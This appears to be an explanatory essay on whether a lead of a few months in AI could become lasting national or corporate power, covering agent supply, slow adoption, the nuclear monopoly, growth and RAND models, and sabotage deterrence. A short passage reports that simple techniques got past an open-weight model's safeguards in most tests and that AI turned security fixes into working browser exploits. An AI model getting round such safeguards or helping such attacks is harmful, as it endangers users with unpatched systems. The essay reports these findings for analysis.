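The total supply of AI agents is also limited. Stewart cites an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion could soon exist, about one for every four people in the world. That is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models, and there would be far fewer if they ran on the strongest ones. The computing capacity that agents need is growing quickly, by 4.6 times in a year. But if demand grew faster still, the agents would go to whoever paid most, and prices might stop falling for a while.

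Kurzweil responds to such worries by arguing that basic access matters most, as it did with AIDS drugs. This is a good argument about the first copy of an AI, because a person with no doctor nearby gains more from one competent medical adviser than a rich person gains from a thousandth.

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly buyers on OpenRouter abandon a leading model, which gives some indirect evidence about which uses need only a basic version. Over all uses, the typical model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. Its share of use halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but doesn't shrink at all in translation. People who need a translation seem to stop looking once they have a model that does it well, while programmers keep moving to the best one.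 OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so other buyers probably move more slowly.

Programmers may switch because their hardest tasks are still beyond any model, not necessarily to beat one another. Where people do compete, the effect of cheap AI depends on how soon extra effort stops helping. If an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's operation, one competent AI could find the clause that settles the matter and write the appeal, and the insurer would gain little from running a thousand more. The patient would be better off than when the insurer had lawyers and the patient had nobody. In a contest to find flaws in a computer network or predict share prices, the thousandth copy may still find something the others missed, so the side with more money keeps its advantage.

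### Organisations change more slowly than prices

People may also have cheap AI without being able to make good use of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that use lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields.

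Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these delays as fixed. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want AI to fit existing institutions. For drug development, they would ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. The pace of adoption could therefore vary a great deal between countries, depending on how willing each is to change its rules.

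If they are right, a short delay in getting the best AI matters less for most users. A hospital that needs five years to reorganise its work loses little by waiting one year for a model to become 13 times cheaper. But when most organisations adapt slowly, the fastest gain an advantage, and cheap AI could leave a well-run firm further ahead of a badly run one. Earlier technologies also had uneven effects, as poor countries were still using them less intensively than rich ones long after they arrived.

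The delays are probably shortest inside the AI companies. Improving software requires no clinical trials, and the people who build the models can start using them months before anyone else. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before concerns this kind of work, which slow change in hospitals would do little to hold back.

Another reason Kapoor and colleagues doubt forecasts of runaway self-improvement is that AI does much better on tasks with checkable results than on open-ended ones. Kapoor was also among the researchers who had experts grade the two AI-written papers, and the experts rejected both. So the claim that organisations set the pace relies partly on a judgement about what AI can do, and that judgement could soon be out of date.

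The argument also depends on access to highly capable models, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to remain widely available. If a company kept its strongest models for its own research, other organisations would have nothing comparable to adopt, so reorganising, however quickly, would not let them catch up.

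## Could a lead of a few months become lasting power?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. It didn't take over the world or stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A company or country that was a few months ahead in AI would have much less time to turn its lead into lasting power.

### Four years with the only bombs

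The American nuclear monopoly was a smaller advantage at first than it sounds. For the first year or two the United States had only a handful of bombs, probably too few to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. By the time it had a large stockpile, the Soviet Union was about to test a weapon of its own. American leaders also had little desire to start another world war, so we can't infer from the episode what a more ruthless government would have done.

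Ideas about the atomic bomb spread much faster than the means to make one. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that after news of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, three physicists independently realised within about a week that a chain reaction was possible. But the American project employed about a thousandth of the country's population at its peak and spent about 60% of its budget on separating uranium. The United States and Britain tried to control the supply of uranium, and by the end of the war they held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. This could only delay other countries, because low-grade ore is plentiful.

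AI has the same split between ideas and factories, but a model's weights are a finished product. A thief can run them on any suitable chips, whereas a spy with the plans for a bomb still needs uranium and a reactor. Easy copying also helps the leader, because a company that trains a better model can run it the same day on every chip it owns, while each new bomb needed more uranium or plutonium. A lead in AI would therefore reach full strength much sooner than the nuclear lead did, but theft could also end it much sooner.

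Nobody can copy weapons, robots or power stations the way they can copy software. Whether a short lead in AI lasts therefore depends on how long the leader takes to turn better software into something that followers can't quickly copy.

### Hacking and military force

Hacking is probably the fastest way to use a lead, since it needs no new factories. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similar skills, and that in tests simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such comparisons. Still, a government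 that had kept Mythos Preview to itself could have spent those five months breaking into its rivals' systems.

Finding a flaw first doesn't protect anyone until users have installed the fix. GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox exploited the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the attacks worked on six recent releases. Loading a web page would have been enough for an attacker to steal a user's files and passwords.

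So a delay can do harm even when it is much shorter than the usual lag between AI developers. The result also gives a reason to doubt that the leader in AI could make its rivals harmless, because a country with second-best AI could still do a lot of damage in return. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, but it was still dangerous to anyone who was slow to update.

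Breaking into a rival's computers would also not be enough to rule the rival. In 1945 no other country could answer an American nuclear attack in kind, but a leader in AI today would face several nuclear powers, some with missiles on submarines that spend months at sea. It would have to be confident of disabling nearly all of these weapons, because a single submarine can destroy several cities. New defences or weapons might make this possible, but the leader would have to build them in large numbers, and a lead of four months leaves little time for that. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligent AI would find a way that needs no large factories, but this is a guess about an AI that doesn't exist yet.

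A group seeking power in its own country would face fewer physical obstacles, since it could take over the existing army and police. Officials and soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but obedient AI systems might replace many of them. A lead over foreign rivals would hardly matter to such a group. Kokotajlo gives the example of a company that gains control of the American government.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

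A country could also pull ahead through economic growth, without attacking anybody. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts from the idea that AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

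Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one bloc of countries produces 60% of the world's output and at first grows by 6% a year, while the rest of the world produces 40% and grows by 4%.

| Year | Leading bloc's output | Rest of the world's output | Leading bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
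| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the leading bloc's share would stay at 60%. Under the formula, the bloc's output becomes infinite shortly after the last row of the table, so the formula must stop holding at some point. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. His argument requires growth to keep accelerating until output doubles every couple of years or faster.

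To turn its lead into lasting power, a country would need to produce more than half of world output. Otherwise, if all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would outgrow the leader's. The United States has the largest national economy but produces only about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take it past half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. Britain's rise took generations, however. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a group of countries could meet the condition without such a rise.

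The leader would also have to withstand a break in trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover the know-how of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Davidson imagines that breaking off trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which leaves the leader's share of world output unchanged. He adds that when an economy doubles every year or even every week, a temporary loss may seem worth accepting for dominance.

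But the losses might not be equal. Suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and falls to a third of that, while the others, who can still trade among themselves, fall only to two thirds of their 40. The leader would then have 20 units and the others about 27. Its share of world output would be about 43%, and it would no longer be on course to outgrow them.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. He considers this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and then doubled its holdings every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimated that physical capital would double only about once a year when AI could first do all human work. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years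 to reach $400 trillion. To reach it within a four-month lead, the company would have to double its capital every two weeks. He later wrote that fast doubling was more plausible if the company started after a software explosion, when it would have far better AI to design its robots.

### Keeping rivals from catching up

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the others is that the others could copy its technology. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States partly because they could adopt technologies that already existed. A leader in AI might keep its models secret, but once it sold robots or chips abroad, buyers could take them apart to learn how they work.

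American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. They could earn a lot by, for example, showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales and make its own country poorer for a time. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, which he considers most likely if democratic countries join to exclude authoritarian ones, or if a small group seizes power and sets out to dominate.

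One reader disagreed in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that leaks would nearly stop once AI systems had replaced a company's human researchers, because no human employee would know the secrets and there would be no jobs for human spies. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, the reader concluded. This is a good argument about research secrets, but customers could still study the products. Other countries would also have to tolerate being overtaken by a nation they could easily blockade.

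Controls on chips would slow followers more reliably than secrecy, because chips can't be downloaded. Control of 90% of the good uranium ore didn't prevent a Soviet bomb, but it probably delayed one. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and supplies it captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Export controls may likewise delay China's AI developers by years without stopping them. That delay could be decisive if the leader needed only a few years to build up an overwhelming industry.

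A single company might try something similar by buying up most of the world's AI chips. Investors might fund this if the company's AI were much better than anyone else's, and the company could probably make better use of each chip than its rivals could. It might also lobby for rules that hurt its rivals, or attack their computers.

Even a large economic lead could be temporary, because followers would catch up if technology eventually stopped improving. To stay ahead, the leader would need to take something that followers couldn't get by catching up technologically. Davidson's example is space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that had 90% of world output when it became possible to collect the rest might claim 90% of it permanently, or more if arriving first gave a large advantage. Other countries would have strong reasons to object, and Davidson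 doesn't try to settle whether they could stop it.

### A model of lasting economic dominance

In a RAND study, Tobias Sytsma tries to work out when a temporary lead grows by itself. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as one in which the leader's gains keep widening the gap until the follower can no longer realistically close it. The study leaves open whether such an advantage would bring military or political power.

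Sytsma's model tracks the gap between two blocs in the quality of technology (x), the use of AI across the economy (z) and AI hardware (h). These gaps are logarithms, so zero means that the blocs are level, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Leaving out the temporary head start, the equations are:

rate of change of x = λx·x + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λz·z − τ(z − h)

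rate of change of h = μy + λh·h

The three λ terms describe what each gap would do if nothing else affected it. A value of −0.14 means that copying and competition would halve the gap about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, so the technology gap feeds itself. The other terms link the gaps:

- β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely.
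- ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use.
- μ measures how much extra income the leader puts into hardware.
- τ measures how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use. This term applies only when z is larger than h, and h then replaces z in the first equation.

The income gap, y, also depends on how much ordinary capital each side has, such as buildings and machines. In the model's fast version, investors immediately put more capital where AI has made it more productive, and with enough hardware y equals x + z. In the slow version, the capital gap gradually follows the income gap. Slow investment delays the effect of a technological lead on income, but it can't stop a self-reinforcing lead when hardware is plentiful.

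A lead can grow in three ways, the simplest of which is self-improvement. With the values Sytsma tried, a positive λx always widens the gaps eventually.

The second is what he calls a development flywheel. Wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI attracts more use. With enough hardware, the gap grows if βρ is larger than λx·λz. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower is constantly copying the leader.

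The third way is through hardware. The leader earns more, buys more chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the gap grows if βμ is larger than λx(λh + μ). Suppose λx and λh are −0.2 and β is 0.9, near the top of Sytsma's range. The lead then fades if μ is 0.01 and grows if μ is 0.1, with the threshold at about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, these values correspond very roughly to investing 1%, 10% and 3.6% of a year's economic output in AI infrastructure.

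In this case, a shortage of chips protects the leader, since only the leader can afford to expand. Britain eventually lost its lead in machinery despite its efforts to keep it. The model suggests that a country's lead in AI could last even if its ideas spread as freely as Britain's did, provided its rivals couldn't match its spending.

### How often a lead became extreme

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

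| Length of initial head start | Share reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Share reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share by less than 20 percentage points. In the model, the length of the lead matters less than whether the gap reinforces itself. If it does, even a three-month advantage can become huge. But about 21% of the runs returned towards equality even after a two-year head start. In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

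Dominance took much longer to reach than the head start lasted. In Sytsma's summary of the study, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years. A follower would therefore usually have years to respond, although it might not recognise the danger at first.

Sytsma concludes that self-improvement is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. Self-improvement was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Investment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel alone drove two. The flywheel rarely produced such a gap by itself because leaders usually ran short of hardware as they used more AI.

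These shares depend heavily on the values he allowed, and they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs included some self-improvement from the start. Nearly four in five of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the other 1,500. The headline result of roughly one half therefore mostly reflects how often he assumed self-improvement. The study supports the claim that self-improvement is "not necessary" for extreme dominance, but it also suggests that such dominance within 20 years would be uncommon without it.

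The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumed that AI software improves by 1.4 logarithmic units a year, which means doubling every six months, and that automation makes this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of software progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. Multiplying 1.4 by 3, 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.53. This is a difference in growth rates, but the model multiplies it by the size of the gap. The model and the calculation agree when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a larger lead, the model makes the gap grow faster than the calculation implies.

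The model also keeps its parameters constant and allows a widening gap to grow without limit. Copying might become easier as the gap widened, because the follower would have more to copy. Sytsma says this would make the gap very large but finite in some of the cases where the model has it growing forever. The follower might be little better off, but the difference matters for whether the advantage is permanent.

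The model's other simplifications could bias the result in either direction. In the model, AI can do any work that people do, and it reliably obeys its owners. Each economy makes one product and has a fixed savings rate. There are only two blocs, with no trade in goods, no alliances and no third countries. When Sytsma let people remain better than AI at some work, dominance was still possible, but the timing could change. Leaving out alliances probably makes dominance look easier than it would be, since other countries have good reasons to ally against a leader.

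### When the follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested two responses by a follower, starting when the leader's income was five times its own. In the first, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, which slows the leader's research and data centre construction. The second, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how many runs each response kept from reaching a hundredfold gap.

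| Response | Avoided, with self-improvement | Avoided, without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

With self-improvement, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average in the runs where the gap still occurred. Starting strong denial much earlier raised its success rate to about 25%. Sytsma stresses that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but his results support this best in the runs with self-improvement. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and the strength of the response made a large difference. Those results come from only about 80 runs.

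The follower would probably struggle to carry out the more effective policy. The United States can restrict China's chips because it and its allies control much of the supply. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could do the same only if it or its allies made something the leader couldn't replace. It would also have to know whether self-improvement was driving the gap, and it might not find out until denial could achieve little.

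### Coalitions and trade

A coalition of followers could be much larger than the leader. If the leader produced 40% of world output, the others together would produce 60%, and by Davidson's own argument they could outgrow the leader. To do so, they would have to trade freely with each other and resist offers from the leader, which could promise its best AI to any country that left the coalition.

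Members of a winning bloc would also have to trust each other. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc that shared an ideology, or a single country, whose government could prevent a part from breaking away.

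Suppliers have a simpler source of power. A company such as ASML can ask for a large share of the profits before it helps the leader build better chips. ASML's position is stronger when the lead is shorter, because it can refuse a bad offer and deal with the follower a few months later. The leader could weaken that position by copying ASML's machines, but this would take time even with much better AI, because somebody would still have to make and test thousands of parts.

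### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Rivals might act before they know whether they can catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state trying to gain a monopoly on advanced AI must expect its competitors to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider MAIM the default because spying and sabotage are relatively easy and the threat needs no treaty. They think it might lead to a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

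If they are right, a short lead would rarely become lasting power, because rivals would act first. A short lead is also easy to erase. An attack that delays the leader by four months removes a four-month lead, provided it comes before the leader's AI has started to improve quickly.

But rivals have to notice the danger first. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with AI risk, identifies a key assumption that there is some level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. A software explosion might offer little to detect, because it could happen in a few months inside data centres that already exist.

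*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default. The paper adds that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it, but that governments could deliberately increase both abilities. They might, for instance, prepare ways to disrupt a rival's chip supply.

Better AI could also make the leader harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert attacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that could no longer quietly spoil a rival's training run might have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and accepting defeat.

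In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They fear that a race for superintelligence could produce confrontations worse than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear. A city in ruins is unmistakable, but countries could easily disagree about which training run was dangerous enough to justify an attack, or about whether a failed run was an accident.

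In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be inclined to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine, so they want governments to make sabotage more predictable. This reasonably answers the objection that sabotage is risky, since the alternative may be the same sabotage with no agreed limits, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Deterrence looks most credible against a large new data centre or an industrial build-up, which satellites can see, and least credible against a sudden improvement in software.

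### If progress needs chips and factories

So far, software has given the leader its best chance to act before others can react, because one company can improve it with chips it already has. If software progress stalled and further gains required better chips, the leader would need many more partners. NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Any of these countries could demand a share of the benefits or sell to a rival.

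Power would spread further if progress depended on building many more chip factories, power stations and robots. Countries with minerals, cheap energy or large manufacturing industries could contribute. China would be in a much stronger position than it is in software. Forethought thinks a massive industrial build-up would help China pass half of world output if it led in AI.

Followers would also have more time to respond. A new chip factory takes years to build, so a four-month lead in software would cover only a small part of its construction. Rivals could watch the work, form alliances, restrict supplies or build factories of their own.

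The slower route could still end in dominance. Davidson and his colleagues think that growth is more likely to keep accelerating once AI can improve chips and build factories as well as write software. A country that got well ahead at that stage would own machines that nobody could steal by copying a file, and the income from them would pay for more. Its lead would take longer to build than a lead in software but would be harder to close.
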